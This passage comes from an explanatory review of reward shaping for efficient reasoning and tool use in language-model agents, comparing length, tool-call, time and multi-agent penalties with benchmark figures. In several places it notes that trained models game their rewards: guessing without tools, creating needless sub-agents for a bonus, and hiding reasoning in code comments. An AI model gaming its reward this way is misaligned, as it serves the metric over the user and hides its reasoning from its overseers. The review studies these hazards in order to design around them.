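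Arora and Zanette also found a problem with GRPO. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels α. The three example answers then have advantages of about +1.11, +0.20 and −1.31, whether α is 0.2 or 0.002, so lowering α to protect accuracy has no effect in such groups. In the experiment, this normalisation caused both length and accuracy to fall sharply, so they subtracted the average reward of the other responses and left out the division. Dr. GRPO also omits the division, for other reasons.

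*ThinkPrune* relies on the cap alone, with no separate penalty. The cap is included in the model's instructions and shrinks from about 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Under the first cap, the 2,000-token answer in the example earns 1 and the other two earn nothing. After each round of training, Hou and colleagues looked at the versions that kept at least nine-tenths of the original accuracy on earlier AIME problems, and chose the one with the shortest answers.

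| Starting model | Average tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 82.9 → 83.2 | 29.4 → 27.1 | 56.8 → 57.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 88.5 → 86.9 | 40.3 → 36.5 | 65.7 → 63.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 95.1 → 93.8 | 78.8 → 72.5 | 85.6 → 82.4 |

The gradual schedule helped the two small models. Going straight to a limit of 2,000 tokens left the distilled model at 4,650 tokens with slightly lower accuracy, and lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy by another 1.5 points. The schedule made no such difference for QwQ-32B. The models could also exceed the limit. In tests that allowed up to 32,768 tokens, the distilled model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems, so it had kept some ability to reason at length.

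Average accuracy rose only for the distilled model, which had not had reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, which is that same model after reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B, which had also had such training, both lost accuracy, though the rule for choosing versions allowed some loss in exchange for shorter answers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the length penalty more directly. Reinforcement learning under a 4,096-token limit shortened answers while generally holding or improving accuracy, and adding a mild length penalty shortened them further.

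### Why one price falls hardest on hard problems

In all three *ThinkPrune* runs, AIME scores fell by more than MATH-500 scores. A flat penalty per token would produce this pattern. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, and a model can attempt a hard problem in 1,000 tokens with a 30% chance of success or in 15,000 tokens with a 55% chance. The short attempt earns 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 on average, and the long one earns 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. Training will then favour the short attempt and give up nearly half the successes. On an easy problem, where the model already succeeds 95% of the time with 1,000 tokens, the same penalty removes only unnecessary tokens.

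A flat penalty per token can be reasonable. If a thousand tokens cost a user 2% of what a solved problem is worth, a longer attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points for every extra thousand tokens. But a penalty large enough to eliminate padding may be too large for the problems on which people most want the model to persist.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a flat penalty for every reasoning step on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Accuracy was 2.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024 than with the same training without the penalty.

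The simplest response is to compare answers only with other answers to the same problem, as *Kimi k1.5* and Arora and Zanette do. If all the correct answers to a hard problem are long, none of them loses much reward for its length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for Arora and Zanette's normalisation. Some pressure to shorten answers remains, because longer-than-average answers to a hard problem still lose reward. A short correct answer to such a problem may also just have been lucky.

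A stronger response is to make the length penalty depend on how often the model solves each problem, as *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) does. For example, if the largest possible penalty is 0.2 times the share of attempts that are correct, a long answer can lose up to 0.2 on a problem that the model solves in all eight attempts, but only 0.025 on one that it solves once. The method also partly corrects itself, because if shorter reasoning starts to cause failures, the solve rate drops and so does the penalty.

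*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several variants. One formula penalizes long responses less, to leave room for difficult questions. Su and Cardie adjust the penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes. The developers of Light-R1 limit the bonus for short correct answers, to prevent what the survey calls a "length collapse" early in training.

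Solve rate is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it is also low for problems the model can't solve at any length. A penalty based on solve rate is therefore most lenient on the problems where every token is wasted. The rate is also noisy with only eight or sixteen attempts per problem.

The comparison by Li and colleagues gives some support to difficulty-dependent penalties. They tested LASER-D, the difficulty-aware method from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, against ThinkPrune on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Across five mathematics benchmarks, LASER-D averaged a score of 50.8% using 5,726 tokens, and ThinkPrune averaged 47.7% using 5,250. On AIME 2024, LASER-D scored 30.8% and ThinkPrune 24.7%. The two methods differ in more than their treatment of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feature.

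### Charging for the wasteful part of an answer

All the penalties described so far apply to a whole response, so under GRPO they reduce the credit for the insight that solved the problem as much as for the third check of the result. In 2026, several groups tried to penalize the unnecessary reasoning specifically.

Jiang and colleagues found that much of a model's late reasoning was unnecessary, though not all of it. They took the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's reasoning on MATH-500 and divided it at points of high entropy, where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" are common at these points. Removing everything after the last such point saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

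SWAP, a method from Li and colleagues, divides a response into steps of about 350 tokens and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. A step contributes information if it raises the log-probability of that answer. In their initial analysis, only 4% of steps made a large contribution, and the share was lower in long responses.

SWAP then takes the median length of the group's correct answers as a target, and charges a correct answer that exceeds it

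P = (length − target) / target

In the example of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, the target is 5,000 and the longest answer has P = 1. SWAP divides this penalty among the steps in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain in log-probability and τ is a constant. If τ is 1, a step with a gain of 2 receives about a seventh of the penalty given to a step with no gain. Each step also earns a reward for any progress beyond the best point so far. These step rewards affect only correct responses, so the method doesn't train the model to give short wrong answers.

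The developers compared several versions on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which shows what each part did. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty on the whole response, no progress rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
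| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the accuracy gain, 4.8 of 5.7 points, came without any length penalty. Penalizing the low-information steps used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading the same penalty evenly, at equal accuracy. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP cut the average from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%. The small model didn't improve on every benchmark; its AIME 2025 score fell from 23.5% to 23.3%.

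Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, the method of Jiang and colleagues, applies the length penalty to even less of the response. It leaves the advantages of wrong answers unchanged and uses the shortest correct answer in the group as a reference. In a longer correct answer, it reduces the advantage only of tokens that come after the reference length and are among the 10% with the highest entropy. The reduction grows with the answer's excess length. In the running example, the 2,000-token answer keeps its full advantage, while the 10,000-token answer loses some on at most 1,000 tokens, all past the 2,000th.

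Jiang and colleagues tested both distilled models on two sets of benchmarks. The easier set contained GSM8K, MATH-500, the AMC competition and OlympiadBench. The harder set contained two years of AIME, law-school admission questions (LSAT) and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Benchmarks | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 6,467 → 3,048 | 64.9% → 68.7% |
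| 1.5 billion | Harder set | 14,477 → 6,894 | 27.0% → 29.9% |
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 4,712 → 2,510 | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| 7 billion | Harder set | 11,631 → 5,940 | 45.1% → 47.1% |

In the same comparison, a uniform length penalty brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 2,895 tokens on the mathematics set but lowered its accuracy to 71.3%. Entropy-Sparing had one loss that the averages don't show, a drop in the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.7% to 91.7%. Penalising random tokens instead of high-entropy ones lowered accuracy there to 88.5%, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters. However, the random version also produced shorter answers, so some of its loss in accuracy may come from cutting more tokens.

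The method uses the shortest correct answer as its reference, but on a problem at the edge of the model's ability, that answer may be a lucky guess. Everything beyond the guess's length then counts as surplus. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest correct answer isn't always a valid standard, and that they tested only one family of small models.

The length penalty can also depend on the kind of work a passage does. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) builds on DECS, an existing method that penalises later computation more than the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A small text classifier labels each passage as reasoning, execution (carrying out a calculation) or revision, and a passage can have more than one label. Reasoning passages receive 0.9 times the usual penalty, execution and revision passages receive the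 full penalty, and passages that repeat an earlier sentence word for word receive 1.1 times the penalty. If a correct response fills half of the 16,384 tokens allowed, the usual penalty is 0.05, so these adjustments change it by about 0.005.

The effect was correspondingly small. On 1,379 questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, the finer penalty cut the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's average length from 7,188 tokens with DECS to 6,963, or 3.13%, while accuracy stayed at 62.07%. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. On GPQA, the finer penalty saved almost no tokens, and accuracy fell from 34.1% to 32.7%, a difference that could be chance. A version that penalised only repetition saved hardly any tokens, so the labels contributed something. But the classifier missed 35 of 62 passages of revision in one test,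 and revision is where much of the redundant checking should be. DECS had also already removed much of the waste, so there was less left to cut.

### Toggle

A length penalty that works well at one token budget can leave a model unable to use a larger one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to benefit when later allowed more tokens, and fell back on abbreviated reasoning even for complex problems. The paper calls this "length-overfitting".

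Its remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards every m training steps. In one phase, the model gets the ordinary reward for correctness and may write up to the maximum length. In the other, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits a budget for that problem:

reward = correctness, if length ≤ budget or the group's accuracy is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The team sets the budget once, at the start of training, to a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers. If the correct answers have 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens and the percentile is the 50th, the budget is 5,000. The longest answer gets no reward in the budget phase and full reward in the other phase. The budget doesn't apply if the model solves the problem too rarely, so Toggle also includes a penalty that depends on the solve rate.

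Unlike a shrinking limit, this gives the model regular practice at both ways of working. The Kimi Team tested it on K2 Thinking, from a family of models with about a trillion parameters. Output fell by 25–30% on average, with what the team called "a negligible impact on performance". Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became less common. When the team trained only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and its accuracy fell marginally.

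The finished K2.5 scored higher than K2 Thinking on all seven reasoning benchmarks. It wrote fewer tokens on six of them and slightly more on the seventh, GPQA. On AIME 2025, for example, it wrote 25,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The two models differ in many ways besides Toggle, so these results are only weak evidence for the method.

### From mathematics to agents

The savings in these studies shrink as the models grow. SWAP saved 64% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 51% on the 7-billion one, Entropy-Sparing about half on both, and Toggle 25–30% on K2 Thinking. This is only a rough pattern because the studies used different tests and penalty strengths, but it would be unwise to expect a leading model to halve its output without losing performance. There is less evidence from outside mathematics. The abstract of *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*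 reports 40% shorter responses and 14% better performance on logic problems, and 33% shorter responses with unchanged performance on mathematics.

Some of the design lessons should apply directly to agents. Arora and Zanette's point about GRPO is arithmetic, so if every rollout in a group succeeds and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty per token or per call, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that penalty rate too. For the same reasons as in mathematics, it makes sense to compare an agent's successes only with other successes on the same task, and to ease the penalty on tasks the agent rarely completes.

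The finer methods are harder to transfer to agents. SWAP needs a known correct answer whose probability it can measure after each step. A mathematics problem usually has one, but many different patches can fix the same bug, and the probability of the original author's patch is a poor measure of progress toward a different patch. Using the shortest success as a reference is also riskier for an agent, because the length of a successful run depends partly on what the tools happened to return. An agent may find the right page with its first query, or it may need five more after an equally sensible first query.

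Late checking also has a different value for agents. When a model rechecks a calculation in its reasoning, it uses information it already had, and Jiang and colleagues could often delete that part of the reasoning with little loss. An agent that runs the tests after editing a program gets new information. Poolside penalises its agents for stopping too early for this reason, and a length penalty would encourage them to stop early if it counted the tokens the agent writes to make the check.

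Above all, the tokens an agent writes may be a small part of its cost. In the earlier example, 60 tool calls each return 2,000 tokens. If the agent also writes 200 tokens per turn, which stay in its context, it writes about 12,000 tokens over the whole rollout and reads about 4 million. Writing half as much in each turn would reduce the reading by less than 5%, whereas making half as many calls would reduce it by about three-quarters. Written tokens usually cost more than read ones, and a length penalty would save more with an agent that reasons at length between calls. But a penalty on written tokens alone gives the agent no direct reason to make fewer calls, and the agent can lower the penalty by looking up things it could have worked out.

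## The case for charging for tool calls, turns and waiting time

An agent can write very little and still be slow and expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax's M2.5 model used an average of 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per task. MiniMax serves the model at 100 tokens per second, so it could have written at most about 137,000 tokens in that time, or 4% of the total. The rest was text it read, such as instructions, files, tool results and its own earlier turns.

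MiniMax's list prices for that speed are $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.40 per million written. At those prices, the reading would cost about $1.01 per task and the writing at most $0.33, though a large discount for cached text could make the reading cheaper than the writing. Neither figure includes tool fees or the user's waiting time, even though a one-line command can start a test suite that runs for ten minutes.

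A cost term can count calls, turns or time instead, and the choice affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent needs ten independent searches, each of which takes 6 seconds and returns 2,000 tokens. The agent takes 4 seconds to write a turn, and it writes 100 tokens per search and 300 for the answer.

| | Ten searches, one at a time | Ten searches at once | Thirteen searches at once |
|---|---|---|---|
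| Tokens written | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Turns | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Result tokens read | 110,000 | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Waiting time | 104 seconds | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |

A penalty per tool call is the same for the agents in the first two columns, although one takes seven times as long as the other. One of the agents in the last two columns makes three unnecessary searches, but a penalty on time alone would not distinguish it from the other.

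### Multiplying correctness by a factor for tool use

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, start from the assumption that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of tool calls that leads to a correct answer. Their method, OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization), gives the full reward only to a correct answer that uses that number:

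reward = correctness × tool factor

Nobody knows the smallest number in advance. The GRPO version of the method uses n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout on the same question so far. If a rollout makes m calls and n is at least 1, the formula simplifies to

tool factor = sin(π × m / (m + n))

A correct answer with n calls gets a factor of 1, one with twice as many calls gets 0.87, and one with five times as many gets 0.5. If the model has already solved the question without tools, n is 0 and the method uses cos(π × m / (2m + c)) instead, where c is the cap on calls. With a cap of four, this factor falls from 1 for no calls to 0.87 for one call and 0.5 for four. The PPO version always uses the cosine formula because PPO does not compare several attempts at one question in the same update.

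In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four failed and four succeeded with 4, 9, 20 and 60 calls. Under the GRPO version, the successes get rewards of 1, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.20, and the failures get 0. The mean reward is 0.31, so the 60-call success has a normalized advantage of −0.31. Training makes it less likely, but by less than the failures, whose advantage is −0.82. If only the 4-call and 60-call rollouts had succeeded, the mean would be 0.15 and the 60-call success would have a small positive advantage. The method therefore reinforces long successes mainly on tasks the model seldom solves.

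Multiplying the reward by a factor based on the number of calls has an advantage over subtracting a penalty when the agent may fail. In an earlier example, subtracting 0.01 per call made giving up at once better than a long attempt at a hard task. With multiplication, a failed attempt earns 0 however many calls it made, and a success always earns something, so trying is never worse than giving up.

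Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool factor to the correctness score. Training was unstable, and the model could raise its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Suppose a model can guess without searching and be right 30% of the time, or search four times and be right 70% of the time. With a cap of four, the tool factor is 1 for guessing and 0.5 for searching. If the two scores are added, the average reward is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for guessing and 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 for searching, so training favours guessing. If they are multiplied, the average is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 for guessing and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for searching, so training favours searching.

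Much of that difference comes from the weight of the added term. If the tool factor counted a tenth as much as correctness, guessing would earn 0.40 and searching 0.75. Such a term can therefore be safe if its weight is small enough, but the designer has to find out how small.

Multiplication does not fully protect accuracy either. If the guess were right 40% of the time, its average reward would be 0.40, higher than that of the four searches, even though searching gives the correct answer far more often. Wang and colleagues rely on Arora and Zanette's proof, which covers only an ideal model that can learn to answer every question correctly. Such a model could answer without searching, so it would never have to choose between guessing and a more reliable search. The protection is also weaker when the reward includes points for correct formatting, because a well-formatted wrong answer then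 earns more if it used fewer calls. Wang and colleagues find this acceptable because calls that lead to a wrong answer are wasted.

They tested the method on small Qwen models against two existing training recipes that reward only correctness. One trains models to search, with at most four searches, and the other trains them to run code, with at most three runs. The table gives results for Natural Questions (factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from more than one article) and the AIME mathematics competition.

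| Model and algorithm | Test | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | Natural Questions | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 |
| 7 billion, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| 7 billion, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | HotpotQA | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |
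| 1.5 billion, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7% → 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 2.1 → 0.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model had the best result, making 68% fewer tool calls on Natural Questions with almost the same accuracy. However, it differed from the ordinary model on which questions it got right, with 6.5% of all questions answered correctly only by the PPO model and 6.9% only by the ordinary one. The 3-billion-parameter PPO model lost nearly five points of accuracy. Each loss on AIME was one problem out of thirty, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

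The accuracy gains under GRPO are hard to attribute to the tool factor. In the search experiments, Wang and colleagues also changed the model's instructions, telling it to search only when it lacked some knowledge. GRPO training also tended to collapse, and the new reward delayed the collapse, so some of the gain may come from more stable training.

Wang and colleagues argue that penalizing tool calls develops the model's own reasoning as well as reducing cost. They say a model rewarded only for correctness uses tools for what it could work out itself, which they call cognitive offloading. In their PPO runs, the larger model did search more than the smaller one, although it presumably knew more. Responses also became shorter during training, so the model was not simply replacing searches with long reasoning. But the direct evidence for better reasoning is a handful of case studies. A test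 with fixed answers also can't measure the risk that facts have changed since the model learned them, which would make its answers from memory wrong.

On five other sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model made fewer calls than the ordinary model and scored higher on all five. The GRPO model made even fewer, averaging less than one search per question on four of the sets. On one of these, 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several articles, it cut its searches from 2.52 to 0.94 per question, but its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. This looks like a mild case of tool avoidance. The experiments also allowed so few calls that they don't show how the method would work on a repair that takes sixty calls.

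### Allowing some extra calls

The shortest successful attempt may have been partly lucky, and an agent often has good reason to gather information before it acts. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) therefore penalize only the calls beyond an allowance. At IBM, they trained models to use 343 tools in 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop. Each task had a reference solution, and the reward gave credit for every reference step the agent completed in the right order. On its own, that credit encourages extra calls, because each one is another chance to match a step.

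If the reference solution has r calls, the allowance B is r plus a further share of r, rounded up. An agent that exceeds it loses

α × (calls − B) / B

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With a share of one half, a task whose reference solution has four calls has an allowance of six. The successes with 4, 9, 20 and 60 calls then lose 0, 0.5α, 2.3α and 9α. On a task with a 20-call reference, the allowance is 30, and 60 calls lose only α. Extra calls on a long task thus cost less each, and a moderate number cost nothing. The allowance counts calls, not turns, so an agent that correctly makes three calls at once does not exceed it for that reason.

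Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all four improved on three tests of tool use, by 0.1 to 10.2 percentage points. Those gains come from the whole method, including new training data. Removing the adaptive allowance lowered the combined score on the three tests by about nine points, which suggests it helps. Removing a bonus for the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution also lowered the score. That bonus is partly a penalty too, since every call to an unnecessary tool lowers the share.

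The method needs a reliable reference number of calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues got theirs by having another language model do the tasks, then rerunning its calls to check that they worked. If that model made unnecessary calls, the allowance is too high. For most software repairs, nobody knows how many file reads and test runs a good solution requires. An agent also has no incentive to make fewer calls once it is within the allowance, so one that needs four calls can keep making six if six are allowed.

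SlimSearcher, a method for search agents, compares efficiency within a group of rollouts and uses the comparison as a gate. This needs no reference number. A simple gate might give a success an efficiency bonus only if it made no more calls than the median for the group's successes. With successes at 4, 9, 20 and 60 calls, the median is 14.5, so only the first two would earn the bonus. The threshold adjusts to the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. But if every success in the group is wasteful, the least wasteful half still earns the bonus, whereas OTC-PO keeps a record of a shorter solution from an earlier round.

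### A price that falls as the work goes on

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, charges for every unit of effort but charges less for each one as the work goes on. It describes the penalty in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March 2026. Composer 2 is a coding agent that Cursor built by training Kimi K2.5 further on code, then by reinforcement learning in the same harness its customers use. The penalty is

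C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the effort in a rollout. It includes the tokens the model writes while thinking, in tool calls and in its final message, the tokens it reads from tool results, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. It does not include clock time.

The constants k and q set how fast the price falls. At a given x, one more unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. If q is 0, every unit costs the same, and a larger q makes later units cheaper. Cursor has not published its values of k and q or its weights. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the penalty works out as follows:

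| Effort so far (x) | Total penalty C(x) | Price of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

Cursor chose this shape because users feel each additional bit of effort more on an easy request that takes a few tool calls than on a job that takes hundreds. The shape also helps with hard tasks, which a fixed penalty per unit of effort penalizes most. Suppose an agent can make a quick attempt at a hard task, with x = 3 and a 30% chance of success, or a thorough one, with x = 99 and a 55% chance. If the designer multiplies C(x) by 0.01 and subtracts it from the reward, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 for the quick attempt and 0.55 − 0.18 = 0.37 for the thorough one. A fixed penalty per unit that also subtracted 0.02 for three units would subtract 0.66 for 99, and the thorough attempt's expected reward would be −0.11.

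Because of this leniency, waste late in a long job adds little to the penalty. Going from 3 units to 8 adds 2, and so does going from 99 to 120, so the penalty does little to discourage an agent that has already made a hundred calls from making twenty more. The bill for tokens doesn't flatten in this way, and later calls usually cost more than earlier ones because the context keeps growing. Cursor's penalty therefore models a user's patience better than it models what the work costs.

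The formula also does not depend on whether the rollout succeeds. If Cursor applies it to failures too, a quick failure gets a higher reward than a slow one, and the weight of the penalty has to be small enough that an agent can't expect more reward from quitting than from continuing to try.

Cursor reports that such penalties led the model to learn "particularly efficient behaviors", such as parallel tool calls. A penalty that counts turns would be expected to encourage these, since making all the searches at once in the ten-search example saves nine turns and 90,000 tokens of reading. However, Cursor's report is an observation from training, not a controlled comparison.

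Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, for the same reason that Arora and Zanette left out that step. During training, Cursor also noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. It says that it sometimes adds new rewards to deal with habits of this kind, but doesn't say what caused this one. A penalty that put more weight on thinking than on the text of tool calls could explain it, because moving the thinking into the code would then reduce the penalty.

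### Charging for waiting time

MiniMax includes time itself in the reward. A rollout's duration depends on how fast the model writes, how long each tool runs, and whether the agent waits for one result before asking for the next. MiniMax described its reward for completion time in February 2026, and gives a formula in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026):

speed reward = h(completion time / reference time)

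The function h falls as the ratio rises, so a faster rollout gets a larger speed reward. MiniMax adds a weighted speed reward to the task reward, along with a weighted process reward that penalises faults such as malformed tool calls.

The speed reward favours parallel calls more directly than counting tokens or calls does. The agent that makes its ten searches at once finishes in 14 seconds instead of 104, with the same number of calls and written tokens. It also gives an agent a reason to choose a fast tool over a slow one, or to run only the tests that its change affects.

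Some work can't run in parallel because the agent needs one result to choose its next call. A speed reward still encourages it to guess ahead. Suppose the relevant function is in one of three files, with nothing to indicate which. At 10 seconds per turn, opening the files one at a time takes two calls and 20 seconds on average. Opening all three together takes 10 seconds but always uses three calls, so the agent reads 50% more files on average. That may be worthwhile when someone is waiting for the answer, but the extra reading is wasted when the agent works overnight.

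Clock time is also noisier than a count of calls. The same actions may take longer when a search engine is slow or when many rollouts share the same machines, so training can reward luck as well as speed. Because MiniMax adds the speed reward to the total, its formula, like Cursor's, can favour a quick failure over a slow one. Completing the task is still far more valuable if the weight on speed is small, but the formula doesn't require a small weight.

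MiniMax published timings for M2.5 and its predecessor, M2.1, on SWE-bench Verified:

| | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | −5% |
| Time per task | 31.3 minutes | 22.8 minutes | −27% |

MiniMax calls this 37% faster, meaning that M2.5 completes 37% more tasks in a given time. Time fell about five times as much as tokens did, so anyone who measured only tokens would have missed most of the improvement.

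The figures don't show how much the speed reward contributed. MiniMax credits better task division, more efficient token use and faster serving, and also mentions improvements in parallel tool calling. The speed reward could have encouraged the agent to divide tasks better and call tools in parallel, but faster serving doesn't come from training. M2.5 was also a better model in general. It got better results than M2.1 on several search benchmarks in about 20% fewer rounds, and a more capable agent may need less time whatever reward it was trained with. Separating these effects would require training M2.5 with and without the speed reward and running both versions on the same servers.

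### Dividing the work among several agents

Kimi K2.5 can shorten the wait further by splitting a task among copies of itself. In this arrangement, which *Kimi K2.5* calls Agent Swarm, an orchestrator agent creates sub-agents, gives each a part of the task and combines their results. The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. The team used fixed, earlier versions of the model as sub-agents, because a right or wrong final answer is weak evidence of which sub-agent did its part well.

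The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-agents that finish their part) + task reward

The first part is a bonus for creating sub-agents. Without it, an orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which the team calls "serial collapse", and so never learns whether delegating would help. But the orchestrator can easily exploit this bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, so the second part gives credit only for subtasks that sub-agents complete.

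Neither bonus rewards something the user wants. A user with a simple question gains nothing from ten sub-agents, even if all ten finish. The team therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. The bonuses help the orchestrator discover parallel work early in training, and later it should work in parallel only where that helps the task.

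After that, a limit on the length of each run supplies the pressure to save time. The team measures length in critical steps, which count the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent in that stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

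Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which need 5, 8 and 12 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The run has 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 critical steps, although the agents take 27 steps in all. If the orchestrator divides the same 25 sub-agent steps more evenly, into 8, 8 and 9, the run has only 11 critical steps. A single agent would need 26 steps, including one to write the answer. Under a limit of 15 critical steps, the single agent would run out before answering, while either division would finish.

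The step limit is not part of the reward, but it discourages long runs in the same way that a cap on calls discourages calls. Unlike elapsed time, the number of steps doesn't depend on how fast the machine is, but counting steps treats a ten-minute test run and a one-second file read as equal.

The team also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The instructions never told the model to work in parallel, but both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

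On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup was larger at higher levels of quality. The best scores also rose, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp. But a single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% on BrowseComp when its harness cleared its history each time the context filled up, so most of the gain there does not require a swarm. The swarm may have helped mainly by giving each sub-agent its own short context.

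In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of training methods for teams of agents, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi's orchestrator the clearest public example of a trained one. He treats the company's figures as reports that nobody has independently reproduced.

The time savings also don't show how much total work the agents do. In the example with three sub-agents, adding a fourth that takes 10 steps leaves the critical steps at 14 but raises the total from 27 to 37. This measure doesn't penalize the fourth sub-agent, even if it contributes nothing. K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents with 1,500 steps between them, according to figures that Zhang collected, and its successor K2.6 can run 300 with 4,000 steps. At that scale, a user could get an answer several times sooner and still pay far more for it. A penalty on total tokens or calls would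 discourage unnecessary sub-agents, but it would also discourage some that save the user time.

Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Among the 84 works in the survey, he found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop.

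## The case for letting the user set the budget

During training, Cursor and MiniMax fixed how strongly the reward favored using less effort, but one setting can't suit both a user who needs a website repaired during an outage and a user who leaves the same repair running overnight.

Supporters of user-set budgets distinguish what a task needs from how much is worth spending on it. The number of calls a repair requires depends on the repair and, to some extent, on the model, since a stronger one may need fewer. The user decides how many calls the repair is worth. Ye and colleagues accordingly call the amount worth spending "a deployment choice" that "should not be fixed in training".

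Under this view, the reward still penalizes cost, but the penalty depends on a limit or setting that the model is given before it starts. This trains one model to work with either few resources or many. By contrast, the Budget Tracker described earlier showed an agent how many calls it had left but did not train it to plan around that number.

### Reasoning to a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, tried this on a model that writes a single answer to a mathematics problem. To each problem they added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

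reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − written tokens|

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the user asks for 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,500 tokens earns 0.85. So does a correct answer of 1,500, because the formula penalises a short answer as much as a long one.

Few users want padding, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further to treat the number as a maximum:

reward = correctness × (0.5 + α × (requested tokens − written tokens)), kept between 0 and 1

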